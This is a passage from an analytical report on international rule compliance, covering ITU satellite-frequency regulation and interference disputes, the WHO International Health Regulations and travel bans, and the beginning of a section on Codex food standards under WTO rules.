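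The Australian operator Optus planned to place a satellite, Optus-11, at 160° east. Companies cannot file for themselves, so the Australian government sent the Bureau the satellite's position, frequencies, power and coverage area under the name AUSSAT-H-160E. The date the Bureau receives a filing determines its priority, because later filings must protect earlier ones from interference. The frequencies must also be in use within seven years of that date. Australia's deadlines were 27 May 2027 for some bands and 13 January 2028 for others, which implies that the Bureau received the filings in May 2020 and January 2021.

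The Bureau has four months to examine and publish a request for coordination. The ITU's *Summary of decisions of the 100th meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2025) records that by November 2025 the Bureau could not keep up with these requests. The ITU has since agreed to strengthen the staff for two years to clear the backlog.

Other governments then have four months to say whether the new satellite would interfere with their own. In several of the procedures, silence counts as no objection. But a government may be silent for reasons other than consent, and the Board faced such a case in 2026. Iran had reported damage to its telecommunications infrastructure from the United States and Israel, and from 28 February the Bureau treated it as objecting to every filing that might affect it. By July Iran had begun to send in comments again.

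Australia must next negotiate with each state whose earlier filing is affected. Engineers on both sides calculate the interference and look for a compromise, such as less power, a narrower beam or a division of the frequencies. The treaty sets no deadline for agreement except the seven-year limit. If talks fail, the Bureau can still record Australia's frequencies, on condition that any interference with the earlier satellite stops at once.

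Finally, a satellite able to use the frequencies must reach the position and stay there for 90 consecutive days. The Bureau checks the assignment against the treaty and enters it in the register.

Optus ran out of time with its satellite. The ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026), which records the Board's decisions from its July meeting, gives the satellite's history.

| Date | Optus-11 |
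|---|---|
| 30 June 2020 | Optus signs the construction contract |
| May 2023 | Planned delivery |
| July to December 2023 | Planned launch |
| 27 May 2027 | First deadline for using the frequencies |
| Mid-August 2027 | Revised delivery date |
| 13 January 2028 | Second deadline |
| Mid to late 2028 | Earliest launch |
| Early to mid 2029 | Arrival at 160° east |

Australia asked for an extension to 27 May 2029 on grounds of force majeure, an event the operator could neither foresee nor avoid. According to *ITU denies Australia's request for satellite launch delay* (Forrester, 2026), design problems had also delayed at least nine satellites for other operators. Optus told the ITU that a simpler satellite would not have been commercially viable. The Board refused the request, reasoning that Optus had knowingly accepted the risk of a complex design on an unproven platform.

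Without an entry, the satellite would keep operating, but Australia could no longer demand that newer satellites protect it from interference. Australia would have to file again, behind every government that had filed in the meantime, and Optus would have to work around their satellites. A company that has spent years on a satellite would have trouble selling capacity on those terms. Optus had arranged to keep up its service on other companies' satellites in the Ku band, which is widely used for television, but it had found no substitute for the other bands.

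Large constellations face further deadlines. An operator that has put its first satellites to use by the end of the seven years must then launch 10 per cent of the constellation within two years of that deadline, half within five and all of it within seven. Governments introduced these milestones so that nobody could reserve spectrum for thousands of satellites by launching one or two.

Liechtenstein's filing for 3ECOM-1, a satellite constellation that the European company Open Cosmos plans to operate, had to reach the halfway deployment mark by 10 June 2026. Open Cosmos had been negotiating to launch 24 satellites that May, but a rocket of the model it planned to use failed in January. It signed with another launch company two days after the deadline. In July the Board asked for more proof that the satellites would have been ready. SatNews' *Open Cosmos Seeks One-Year ITU Regulatory Extension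 After Missing Constellation Deployment Milestones* (2026) reported that the company was still seeking a one-year extension in October. The Board then extended the deadline, according to a press release from Vaduz, *Frist für liechtensteinisches Satelliten-Filing verlängert* (2026). The space journalist Peter de Selding nonetheless reported in November that regulators had set back the company's plans.

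The Board is strict about evidence. In July 2026 it considered five requests for more time and granted none. It refused Australia's and asked Thailand, Oman, Italy and Liechtenstein for further proof. It also noted that it has no power to give a country extra time merely for being a developing country. Several developing countries have asked for this since 2023, but the ITU's radio sector has not done the study members need before they can set criteria.

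At the same meeting the Board removed a Chinese satellite network, BLMIT-1, from the register because China had not answered the Bureau's inquiries. The Bureau had asked China to show that the network was still in operation and to identify the satellite, and had then sent two reminders. The Board did so even though China is one of the ITU's most powerful members.

The ITU itself controls entry in the register, which is a condition of access. ICAO can only tell its members about an unsafe airline regulator and leave them to close their airspace, whereas the Bureau can delete an entry from its own register. The penalty still depends on governments respecting the register's order of priority, which they have good reason to do because each has entries of its own to protect.

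### Why engineers follow voluntary standards

The ITU's standardisation sector, ITU-T, writes recommendations on how telephone and data networks connect. Companies take part alongside governments, and the ITU has more than 1,000 members that are not states. Most technical texts are approved if no one objects during a final four-week comment period. In 2004 Hinricher put the output at about 210 recommendations a year.

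These recommendations can be as exact as any treaty. V.90, a 1998 recommendation, specified how a modem should receive data over an ordinary telephone line at up to 56,000 bits per second and send it at up to 33,600. Manufacturers printed its name on their boxes because a modem that worked differently might not connect to the equipment at the other end of the line. Customers would notice this at once and return the modem, so no inspector was needed. Similarly, a country that ignored E.164, the recommendation on telephone numbers, would make it harder for the rest of the world to call its residents.

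Franzoso explains this by quoting Schermers and Blokker's standard textbook on international organisations. They write that technicians apply the agreed standard whether or not it is binding, because they need a uniform system and have "no acceptable alternative". Hinricher expects that a state that ignored the recommendations would end up isolated by incompatible or outdated equipment.

That explanation fits the standards that succeeded, but it leaves out the ones that failed. In 1984 the ITU's standards committee issued X.400, a recommendation for electronic mail, with the backing of governments and telephone companies. Most of the world's email came to run on SMTP, a simpler protocol that internet engineers had developed outside the ITU. People who send each other messages need a common standard, but the ITU doesn't have to write it. An ITU-T Recommendation becomes binding in practice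 when enough of the market adopts it, and the sector has no way to make that happen. The Radio Regulations do not have this weakness, because no rival body keeps a register of satellite frequencies.

### Incorporation by reference

A voluntary recommendation becomes mandatory if a treaty or national law requires people to follow it. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. The fourth volume of the Radio Regulations consists of recommendations from the ITU's radio sector that became binding this way. Specialists wrote one of them, M.585, which sets the rules for the nine-digit numbers that identify ships' radios, including in distress calls. An article of the treaty requires governments to follow it when they assign the numbers.

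The reference has to use mandatory language, such as "shall", and it normally names a particular edition. If the specialists later revise the recommendation, the old edition remains legally binding until a world conference updates the reference. This means governments don't commit in advance to whatever a technical committee may write, but the law can lag several years behind the engineering.

National regulators do the same. The US Federal Communications Commission requires ships' distress equipment to meet ITU recommendations named in its rules. A shipowner can therefore face American penalties for not following a recommendation that isn't legally binding between states. An ITU-T Recommendation can also become binding through a telecommunications law or the conditions of an operator's licence.

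Treaty drafters can also prevent a reference to a voluntary standard from making it binding. Under Article 1.4 of the 2012 version of the ITU treaty on telecommunications services, mentioning an ITU-T Recommendation does not give it the treaty's legal status. Authorised operators "should comply with, to the greatest extent practicable", the relevant recommendations, and governments must encourage their use "as appropriate". These clauses are legally binding, but it would be very hard for an inspector to show that anyone had broken them. Compliance with V.90, which was not legally binding, was much easier to test.

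### The 2012 split in Dubai

That treaty, the International Telecommunication Regulations, dates from 1988, when state monopolies still ran most telephone networks. It set out general principles for carrying international calls and sharing the revenue. By 2012 private companies dominated the business and much of the traffic had moved to the internet. Governments met in Dubai that December to update the treaty.

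Eighty-nine states signed the result, including Russia, China, Brazil and many Arab and African states. Another 55 that were entitled to sign did not, including the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and most of Europe.

The governments that refused mainly objected to what the text might allow states to do to the internet. A new article called on members to limit unsolicited bulk messages. Critics argued that because a network has to examine messages to identify spam, a government could cite the article to justify censorship. Another article, on network security, raised similar fears. The treaty expressly excluded the content of communications, but opponents did not think this was a sufficient safeguard. They also objected to an accompanying non-binding resolution that encouraged the ITU to take a more active part in internet matters. The United States wanted to leave these to the existing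 mix of companies, engineers, civic groups and governments.

Supporters thought that mixture favoured the United States, where many of the leading companies and institutions were based, and they wanted governments to have an equal voice. Many developing countries also hoped for clearer rules on roaming charges and the cost of international traffic, and for help against spam and fraud, which burden poorer networks more heavily. Some states under American sanctions complained that their citizens had lost access to online services, an issue that helped to break the conference's consensus. African states proposed a line in the preamble recognising member states' right of access to international telecommunication services, and after Iran called for a vote, the conference approved it by 77 to 33, with eight abstentions.

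The ITU describes both the Radio Regulations and the telecommunications treaty as binding on all its members, but different versions of the telecommunications treaty apply to different members. The version agreed in Dubai in 2012 took effect in 2015 between the states that accepted it, and the others remained under the 1988 version.

Refusing to sign had very little effect on the United States, because calls and data kept crossing its borders. A government that left the radio treaty would soon face interference on its own frequencies, and nobody would be obliged to stop it. There is plenty of rivalry at the radio conferences too, but their members need a common text in a way that the states in Dubai did not.

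### Orders without penalties

The ITU cannot fine a member, and its constitution leaves disputes mainly to negotiation, diplomatic channels and arbitration. When one state's transmitters disturb another's, the Board studies the complaint and urges the offender to stop. This works if the interference was unintentional or the offender no longer gains from it. In one case, the United Kingdom complained of interference with BBC broadcasts on 15,295 kilohertz. China monitored the frequency and told the Board that it had found only the BBC's signal. Britain checked daily from 26 March 2026 and found no interference either. In July the Board thanked both governments, without having to decide what had happened earlier.

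The ITU's constitution forbids harmful interference with other members' radio services, and the Radio Regulations prohibit unnecessary transmissions. Russia complained that transmissions from Ukraine had been jamming its Yamal 402 satellite, which carries television and civilian communications, since January 2025. The Board urged Ukraine to observe the rules and asked the Bureau to invite Ukraine to investigate. Lithuania complained that jamming and false signals were disrupting satellite navigation, and that mobile networks near the Russian territory of Kaliningrad were suffering interference. Russia had not replied to Lithuania's reports. The Board urged Russia to prevent the transmissions and offered to support a meeting between the two countries.

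Russia and Ukraine are at war, and each gains by jamming while the other obeys the rules, which makes this a pure cooperation problem. The Board's findings carry no consequences serious enough to change those incentives. In January 2025, de Selding was already describing Russian jamming of European satellites as a case of the ITU confronting the limits of its power.

Countries can also fail to comply in peacetime. Italian FM stations have interfered with broadcasts in neighbouring countries for many years, although Italy has accepted a frequency plan for the region. In July 2026 the Board expressed deep disappointment at the lack of progress. The European Commission has opened infringement proceedings against Italy, which can end in fines. France reported that Italy had responded by suspending its bilateral talks on FM frequencies. The Board replied that the proceedings did not release Italy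 from its ITU duties.

The hardest case concerns Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Many Iranians use smuggled terminals to get around their government's censorship and shutdowns. Article 18 of the Radio Regulations requires a transmitting station to have a licence, and Resolution 22 allows ground terminals to operate only where the local government has authorised them. Iran has not authorised Starlink. Norway filed for the satellites in question, so it must keep terminals to authorised territory "to the extent practicable".

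Iran brought its complaint in March 2023. The dispute then depended on those four words, as ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* records meeting by meeting. Norway and the United States answered that Starlink did not sell or activate terminals in Iran, that its contracts prohibited their use there, and that checking the location of every terminal was impracticable. Starlink disabled the individual terminals that Iran identified. The Board was not persuaded, because Starlink showed users in Iran a warning in English and Persian, which suggested that it could detect where they were. The company had also cut off terminals in several other countries, including more than 2,500 in one area.

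The Board concluded in 2025 that the resolution implied a duty to use any available means, including remote deactivation. Norway refused to order this without an explicit requirement, and the United States rejected the Board's reading. Both governments also objected when the Board moved to publish the case on a web page.

In March 2026 the Board found Norway in breach but concluded that it had no authority to suspend the satellites' frequencies for that reason. In July Iran asked again for suspension, neither Norway nor the United States replied, and the Board repeated its decision. At the same meeting it deleted the Chinese network whose government had not answered letters. Members have given the Board power to cancel an entry when a satellite is not in use, but not when a working satellite serves a country without permission.

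Other governments have had more success outside the ITU. Uganda got illegal Starlink terminals switched off within 24 hours, de Selding reported in January 2026. Uganda probably had more leverage than Iran. Starlink may want a licence in Uganda, which gives it a reason to satisfy the regulator, while American sanctions and Iranian policy leave it little prospect of legal business in Iran. Cutting off the terminals in Iran would also help a government that censors its citizens, but the Board has no mandate to weigh this moral argument against enforcement.

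The Board has referred the problem to the 2027 conference in Shanghai, which could add an explicit duty to disable terminals to the treaty or allow frequencies to be suspended. But conferences normally decide by consensus, and the United States, whose company operates the satellites, has already told the Board that it is exceeding its mandate.

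## Disease control: the WHO's International Health Regulations

The WHO's International Health Regulations are legally binding on 197 states, more than belong to the WHO itself. They require governments to watch for dangerous outbreaks, report them quickly and avoid needless interference with travel and trade. Many governments have fallen short on all three. Satellite operators need to be on the ITU's register, but the WHO has nothing comparable to withhold from a government that ignores the Regulations.

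### From quarantine conferences to one rulebook

Twelve governments met in Paris in July 1851 for the first International Sanitary Conference. Cholera had reached Europe twice in twenty years, and each port set its own quarantine, which could hold a healthy ship for weeks. The delegates talked for six months but could not agree on whether cholera passed from person to person. Britain, which had the largest merchant fleet, wanted as little quarantine as possible. The conference produced a draft convention, but hardly any government ratified it.

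The next five conferences also failed to produce a working treaty. The seventh, in Venice in 1892, produced one that covered only cholera and only ships travelling west through the Suez Canal. By then Robert Koch had identified the bacterium that causes cholera, which made the medical debate much less heated.

Governments kept adding agreements on plague, pilgrim ships, aircraft and ships' health papers. The present Regulations list nine concluded between 1926 and 1946 alone. Each bound only the states that had ratified it, so a ship could be subject to several sets of rules on one voyage.

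An outbreak crosses the border of a state that hasn't ratified a quarantine treaty as easily as any other, so quarantine rules need to bind almost every state. Half a century of treaties that needed ratification had not come close to that. In 1946 the WHO's founders therefore included Articles 21 and 22 in its constitution, which let the World Health Assembly make rules on a few technical subjects that bind every member state that doesn't opt out. The Assembly has used this power sparingly, for naming diseases and for controlling their spread.

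In 1951 the Assembly replaced the old agreements with the International Sanitary Regulations, which covered six diseases. It renamed them the International Health Regulations in 1969, and by 1981 it had cut the list to cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments had no duty to report any other disease. SARS, a new respiratory disease that appeared in southern China in November 2002, was not on the list. China told the WHO about it in February 2003, and it eventually killed nearly 800 people in several countries.

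The Assembly rewrote the Regulations in May 2005, and the new version took effect in June 2007. It replaced the closed list of diseases with a rule covering any event that may spread disease internationally, whether the cause is natural, accidental or deliberate. This includes chemical and radioactive releases.

### What a state must do

Each state must first build what the Regulations call core capacities. Local health workers must be able to detect illness or death above expected levels and report it at once. An intermediate level, such as a province, must confirm reports and support the first control measures. National authorities must be able to assess any urgent report within 48 hours, have samples analysed, send out specialists and run an emergency plan around the clock. Separate requirements apply to the main ports and airports. States had five years to do this and could get a two-year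 extension, followed in exceptional cases by up to two more years.

Some of these duties are much more precise than others. An inspector can easily check whether a ministry has an emergency plan, but it is much harder to tell whether a country can detect unusual deaths "in all areas", because that depends on thousands of clinics and on what counts as usual.

The decision chart in Annex 2 is far more definite. It sorts the events a health ministry detects into three groups, which in the 2005 version were as follows.

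| What the ministry has found | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Smallpox, polio from a wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza, or SARS | Notify the WHO, even of a single case |
| Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and similar fevers, West Nile fever, and some diseases of regional concern | Answer four questions |
| Any other event that might concern other countries, including one with an unknown cause | Answer the same four questions |

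The ministry asks whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If any two answers are yes, it must notify the WHO. For example, if a hospital reports nine cases of severe pneumonia that test negative for every known cause, the event is serious and unexpected, so the ministry must notify the WHO even if it has no evidence that the illness can spread. A government that is tempted to keep quiet because it fears travel bans already has a yes to the fourth question, and needs only one more to be obliged to report.

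The government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Because the deadline runs from the assessment rather than from the first patient, a slow local report delays every later step without putting the ministry in breach. The WHO can also act on news from other sources. It must then ask the government concerned to verify the report, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government refuses an offer of help and the risk is large enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other states.

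China's handling of COVID-19 shows the use and limits of this power. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in Beijing found a notice about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health authorities' website. The WHO asked for information on 1 January and got it on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline.

The WHO's director-general decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern". The director-general consults the state where it is happening, and the two have 48 hours to agree. A committee of outside experts then advises the director-general, who makes the final decision. The state can put its case to the committee but cannot postpone the meeting. Directors-general declared eight such emergencies between 2009 and 2024. Each declaration comes with temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them. The Regulations define these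 recommendations as non-binding advice.

A government may go further than the WHO advises, but Article 43 sets conditions. Its measures must rest on scientific principles and the available evidence, and must not restrict traffic more than reasonable alternatives would. If it refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must report the measure and its reasons to the WHO within 48 hours, and review the measure within three months. The WHO can only ask the government to reconsider.

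The regulations have no enforcement mechanism, according to KFF's *The International Health Regulations and the U.S.* (2024), a brief from an American health policy organisation. A state can take another to arbitration only if both have agreed to it.

### How many states have the capacities

The first deadline for the core capacities fell in June 2012. By late 2014, only 64 states, about a third of the parties, had told the WHO that they met the requirements. Another 81 had asked for a second extension, and 48 had not said what they intended to do.

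States must assess their own capacities and report on them every year. Kandel and colleagues (2020), in *The Lancet*, grouped the answers from 182 countries' reports for 2018 into indices such as prevention, detection and response, each on a scale from 1 to 5. On overall readiness for an outbreak, 104 countries (57 per cent) reached level 4 or 5, and 32 (18 per cent) were at level 1 or 2.

Outside researchers have scored countries lower than governments score themselves. The Global Health Security Index, which an American foundation and Johns Hopkins University published in 2019, had researchers use public documents to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries. The average score was 40.2 out of 100. The two figures measure different things, and a country that publishes little will score badly on the index however good its laboratories are. But a government that scores itself for an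 international audience has an obvious reason to be generous.

The WHO offers a better check, the Joint External Evaluation, in which foreign experts review the evidence with national staff and agree on scores. The United States had one in 2016. These evaluations are voluntary, according to KFF, whereas ICAO's Assembly made its audits mandatory.

These scores probably don't predict much. Haider and colleagues (2020) compared countries' external evaluation scores and index scores with how fast they detected and responded to COVID-19 and how many people died. They found no correlation. The United States came first in the 2019 index and later reported more COVID-19 deaths than any other country. These results suggest that a state can meet the requirements on paper and still respond badly, because the scores leave out political decisions. They don't prove that laboratories and surveillance are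 useless, since early death counts depend heavily on testing and on the age of the population.

### Travel bans against advice

On 30 January 2020 the director-general declared COVID-19 an emergency and advised against restrictions on travel or trade. A week later the WHO searched official reports, government statements and the media, and found that 72 states had restricted travel anyway. Only 23 of them had reported this to the WHO, as Article 43 requires.

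The failure to report bans is better evidence of non-compliance than the bans themselves. The WHO's advice was not binding, so a ban that went against it was not automatically unlawful. A government could argue that the evidence was thin and the danger great, and lawyers disagree about how many of the bans would have passed the test in Article 43. Failing to report a ban is much harder to defend. More than two-thirds of these governments did not report theirs, though a single letter would have met the duty.

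The UN's tourism agency found that by 20 April all 217 destinations it followed had travel restrictions, and 45 per cent had wholly or partly closed their borders to tourists. These restrictions are weaker evidence of defiance of the WHO, since by then the virus was nearly everywhere and many governments were confining their own citizens too.

During the West African Ebola epidemic, before COVID-19, nearly a quarter of the WHO's members also imposed travel bans or other measures that the WHO had not called for, according to the independent panel that reviewed its response in 2015.

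Governments have understandable reasons for imposing travel bans. A minister who closes the border needlessly annoys airlines and hotels, but may lose office for wrongly leaving it open. Bans can also delay a disease's spread. In a modelling study in *Science*, Chinazzi and colleagues (2020) estimated that China's closure of Wuhan reduced the number of COVID-19 cases reaching other countries by nearly 80 per cent until mid-February. They also found that cutting 90 per cent of travel to and from China would only modestly slow the epidemic unless countries also reduced transmission at home.

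### The price of reporting early

In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, and South Africa reported it to the WHO on 24 November. Within days dozens of countries had barred travellers from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill in genetic sequencing. Dutch officials then found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it.

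A government that sees this happen has a reason to stay silent about its own outbreaks. Suppose a state with a small outbreak would lose 10 from travel bans and gain 2 from foreign help if it reported at once, for a net result of −8. If it stays silent, there is an even chance that the outbreak dies out unnoticed and the state loses nothing. Otherwise the news gets out later, and the state loses 10 from the bans and another 4 from the larger epidemic, for a total of −14. The average result of silence is −7, slightly better than reporting.

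The last two rows of the table each change one assumption. In the second row, other states follow the WHO's advice, and the loss from travel falls to 3. In the third, they impose bans as before, but the chance that the outbreak becomes known is 80 per cent.

| | Report at once | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Other states impose bans, 50% chance of discovery | −8 | −7 |
| Other states follow WHO advice, 50% chance of discovery | −1 | −3.5 |
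| Other states impose bans, 80% chance of discovery | −8 | −11.2 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the two main duties in the Regulations depend on each other. States report more readily if others show restraint, and each border closure gives the next government less reason to report. The WHO's ability to use unofficial sources also matters, because a state gains from silence only while the secret is likely to hold. Any duty to report serious AI incidents would face the same incentive to stay silent.

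Other states refuse pilots whose licences fall short of the international standard, which encourages compliance. In disease control, states also deny access, but often to travellers and goods from a country that has just complied with the rules by reporting an outbreak.

### The 2024 amendments

In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad set of changes to the Regulations. That May the Assembly agreed only to shorten the timetable for future amendments. They would take effect 12 months after the WHO gave notice of them, down from 24, and states would have 10 months to object, down from 18. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the shorter timetable.

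Members then sent in more than 300 proposals of their own, and on 1 June 2024 they adopted a much shorter set of amendments by consensus. The director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher alert level for a communicable disease that is overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies in several countries. Each state must name a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. The WHO must help states get vaccines, tests and medicines in an emergency. A new mechanism is meant to coordinate funding, but it has no new fund.

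The United States and the European Union wanted a body that would press states to comply, while African governments wanted one that would help them, and the African version largely won. Under the text, the new committee of states is to work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" way. Members also rejected an earlier warning level for events that fall short of an emergency.

For most states these were modest changes. Dalton (2025) told Parliament in *International Health Regulations amendments* that the British government had compared the new duties with its existing practice and already met all but three. It still had to name its authority, add the new alert to its plans and send someone to the committee.

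The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. Eleven states had rejected them by the July deadline, and the WHO prints their letters with the official text:

- Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines said that they needed more time for parliamentary approval or other domestic procedures.
- Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States gave other reasons or none. Israel referred to "current circumstances", Argentina to legal, institutional and budgetary implications, and Italy's letter offers no explanation.

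So most of the eleven states did not object to the content of the amendments. Germany's constitution requires a ratifying law, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*, and ten months was not enough to pass one. When the deadline for opting out comes before a parliament can act, a careful government has to reject the amendments to keep the option of approving them later. Slovakia had warned in 2023 that the shorter period would cause this kind of problem. Eight other states, including France and South Africa, accepted the amendments but used a clause that gives them a further year to change their laws.

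According to WHO figures from after December 2025, the 2024 text was in force for 184 of the 197 parties, by then including Germany. Nine were still under the 2022 version and four under the 2014 one. If the director-general declares a pandemic emergency, some states will not have accepted the 2024 text, which created that category.

### The American rejection and withdrawal

The United States started the amendment process but rejected the amendments after a change of president. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, gave the reasons in a joint statement, which the US health department (HHS) published on 18 July 2025. They objected that governments had drafted the amendments without adequate public input, that the terms were vague, and that the changes expanded the WHO's authority and risked interfering with national health policy. They also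 raised concerns about free speech and privacy.

The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that he regretted the decision, that the amendments were clear about the sovereignty of member states, and that the WHO could not order lockdowns or similar measures. The text supports him on this, since it keeps the WHO's recommendations non-binding and repeats that states have the right to make their own health laws. The American statement also claims that the revisions "compel countries to adopt digital health documents", but Article 35 allows digital or non-digital documents.

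Other objections are better founded. Much of the negotiation did take place behind closed doors, as KFF had reported a year earlier, although the WHO had published the full list of proposals in 2022. The amendments do require states to be able to address "misinformation and disinformation" when they inform the public about risks. Switzerland shared this concern, but it accepted the amendments with a reservation on that point, citing freedom of expression. Such a reservation stands unless a third of the other parties object within three months.

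Separately, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The Regulations also bind states outside the WHO, and the joint statement says that the amendments would have become binding on the United States "regardless of our withdrawal", which implies that the earlier version still binds it. On paper, then, the American government must still notify the WHO of a dangerous outbreak within 24 hours and has a right to the WHO's confidential warnings about outbreaks elsewhere.

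By withdrawing from the WHO, the United States lost its vote in the Assembly that amends the rules, and the WHO lost its largest contributor. The organisation cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. Poorer states get much of their help with laboratories and surveillance through the WHO, so the withdrawal may harm their core capacities more than the legal standing of the Regulations.

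### Where the Assembly chose a different form

The WHO's members have also regulated health matters with the two other powers in its constitution, the recommendation and the treaty. (Food standards, which the WHO sets together with the UN's food agency, follow a procedure of their own.)

In the 1970s campaigners accused companies such as Nestlé of persuading mothers in poor countries to give up breastfeeding for powdered milk, which many had to mix with unsafe water. In May 1981 the Assembly responded with the *International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes*. Under the Code, governments should stop companies from advertising these products to the public and from giving mothers free samples, provisions specific enough for an inspector to check. The Assembly could arguably have issued the Code as a regulation, since Article 21 extends to the advertising and labelling of "biological,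 pharmaceutical and similar products", but members preferred a recommendation in the hope of unanimity. It passed by 118 votes to 1, with three abstentions, and the United States voted against.

The code's effect has depended on national laws. By 2022, 144 of the WHO's 194 members had put at least part of it into law, but only 32 had laws that substantially matched it. This is a weak result after four decades, but a respectable one for a voluntary code. The Regulations legally bind all WHO members, but compliance with them has also been a problem, so the comparison doesn't clearly favor binding rules.

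The Assembly chose a treaty for its response to COVID-19. One of its committees approved the Pandemic Agreement on 19 May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. The United States took no part. The agreement rests on Article 19 of the WHO constitution, so it binds only states that ratify it (Munoz Tellez, 2025, *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*). According to KFF, supporters preferred a treaty because it can cover more subjects than a regulation and might carry more weight with governments. The agreement extends well beyond quarantine to research, manufacturing and the supply of vaccines.

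That ambition has caused delay. Members left the hardest question for an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Countries that find a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return they would get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. In a pandemic, manufacturers that join would aim to set aside 20 per cent of their production for the WHO and donate at least half of that share. The exchange is meant to reward countries that report outbreaks early, which are now punished with travel bans, and this may be why it is so hard to agree on. Poorer states want firm guarantees before they hand over samples, and richer ones are wary of binding their drug companies.

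Governments cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until its annex is ready. They did not finish the annex by the Assembly of May 2026 and now aim for the next one (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration on pandemics, with 153 states in favor and only the United States, Israel and Argentina opposed (Arete News, *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen*, 2026). All three had also rejected the 2024 amendments. The declaration creates no legal duties for any state, whereas the Pandemic Agreement would. The agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect, and as of November 2026 it had none because it was not yet open for signature.

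## Food safety: Codex standards and the World Trade Organization

The Codex Alimentarius, the international food code, is voluntary, but a government that departs from it may expose its exporters to punitive tariffs on more than $100 million of trade a year. Governments that breach the International Health Regulations, which are legally binding, usually face no penalty. The penalty for departing from Codex comes through the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers trade agreements among its members and settles their disputes. Since 1995, WTO dispute panels have judged national food rules against Codex standards. The Codex Alimentarius Commission kept the same committees and voting rules after that change, so food safety is close to a before-and-after test of what happens when countries can be penalized for departing from a voluntary standard.

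### How Codex makes a standard

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the WHO created the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which first met in 1963. It aims to protect consumers' health and ensure fair practices in the food trade. Any member of either organisation can join, and nearly every country has. Veggeland and Borgen (2002), in *Changing the Codex*, counted more than 200 standards for particular foods, over 40 codes of hygiene and technical practice, and standards for about 200 pesticides.

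The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Procedural Manual* (1993) sets out eight steps for making a standard. The Commission decides that a worldwide standard is needed and assigns it to a committee. The secretariat arranges a first draft and sends it to governments for comment, and the committee revises it. At Step 5 the Commission can adopt the text as a draft standard. Governments then comment again, the committee revises again, and at Step 8 the Commission decides whether to adopt the final text. It can also hold a text at Step 8, sometimes for years.

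A member government hosts each committee and pays for it. In 2002 Norway, a major fish exporter, chaired the committee on fish, and Switzerland chaired the one on chocolate. Each country has one vote in the Commission, which can adopt a standard by a simple majority of the votes cast, although it adopts most by consensus.

Independent experts propose the limits for drug and pesticide residues. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives did this for ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. It started from a trial in which a dose of 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight did not affect the hearts of six men. The committee divided this dose by 50, to allow for more sensitive people and for the small size of the trial, and rounded the result down to 1 microgram per kilogram a day. A 60-kilogram adult could therefore safely take in 60 micrograms a day. The committee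 checked its proposed limits against a deliberately large daily helping of meat.

| Food | Daily helping (g) | Limit (micrograms per kg) | Ractopamine eaten (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | 300 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Liver | 100 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Kidney | 50 | 90 | 4.5 |
| Fat | 50 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 500 | | 12.0 |

Someone who ate all of this at the limit would take in a fifth of the safe amount. The experts also allowed for the drug's breakdown products, which add to the total. In 2009 the European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser, objected that a trial on six healthy men was too weak a basis for any safe dose. Even if people dispute the number, a laboratory can test a piece of liver against it. Codex limits were full technical standards well before governments had much reason to follow them.

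### Acceptance one country at a time

Under the original procedure, the Commission sent each new standard to governments, which told the secretariat whether they accepted it. A country that gave full acceptance promised to let products that met the standard circulate freely, and to stop sellers from using the standard's product name for products that did not meet it. A country could also accept with specified deviations, much as states notify differences to ICAO. From 1993 it could declare "free distribution", which meant admitting products that met the standard without having to keep others out.

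For its 1991 session, the Codex Alimentarius Commission received replies from only five countries on food standards (Cuba, Iran, Morocco, New Zealand and Thailand) and eight on pesticide limits, though several delegations added information at the meeting. None of the replies came from the United States, Japan or a member of the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. In 1993 the Commission asked its secretariat to encourage governments to reply, especially those of industrialised importing countries.

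A country that did not reply was treated as having accepted nothing, whereas under tacit acceptance silence counts as consent. Governments gave up some freedom by accepting and lost nothing by ignoring the request. The Codex Alimentarius Commission abolished the acceptance procedure in July 2005. According to the Commission, many delegations on the committee that prepared the decision had argued that members had long since stopped using the procedure and that WTO rules had made it irrelevant.

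### What the WTO agreements added

Governments founded the WTO on 1 January 1995. Every member had to accept a package of agreements, including the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, or SPS Agreement. It applies to national measures that affect trade and protect people, animals or plants from disease, pests, or harmful substances in food. An annex names Codex as the source of international standards on food safety. Four provisions matter most:

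- Article 3.1 requires members to base their measures on international standards where these exist, except as the agreement otherwise provides.
- Article 3.2 protects a member whose measure conforms to an international standard. Panels must treat the measure as necessary to protect health and presume that it is lawful.
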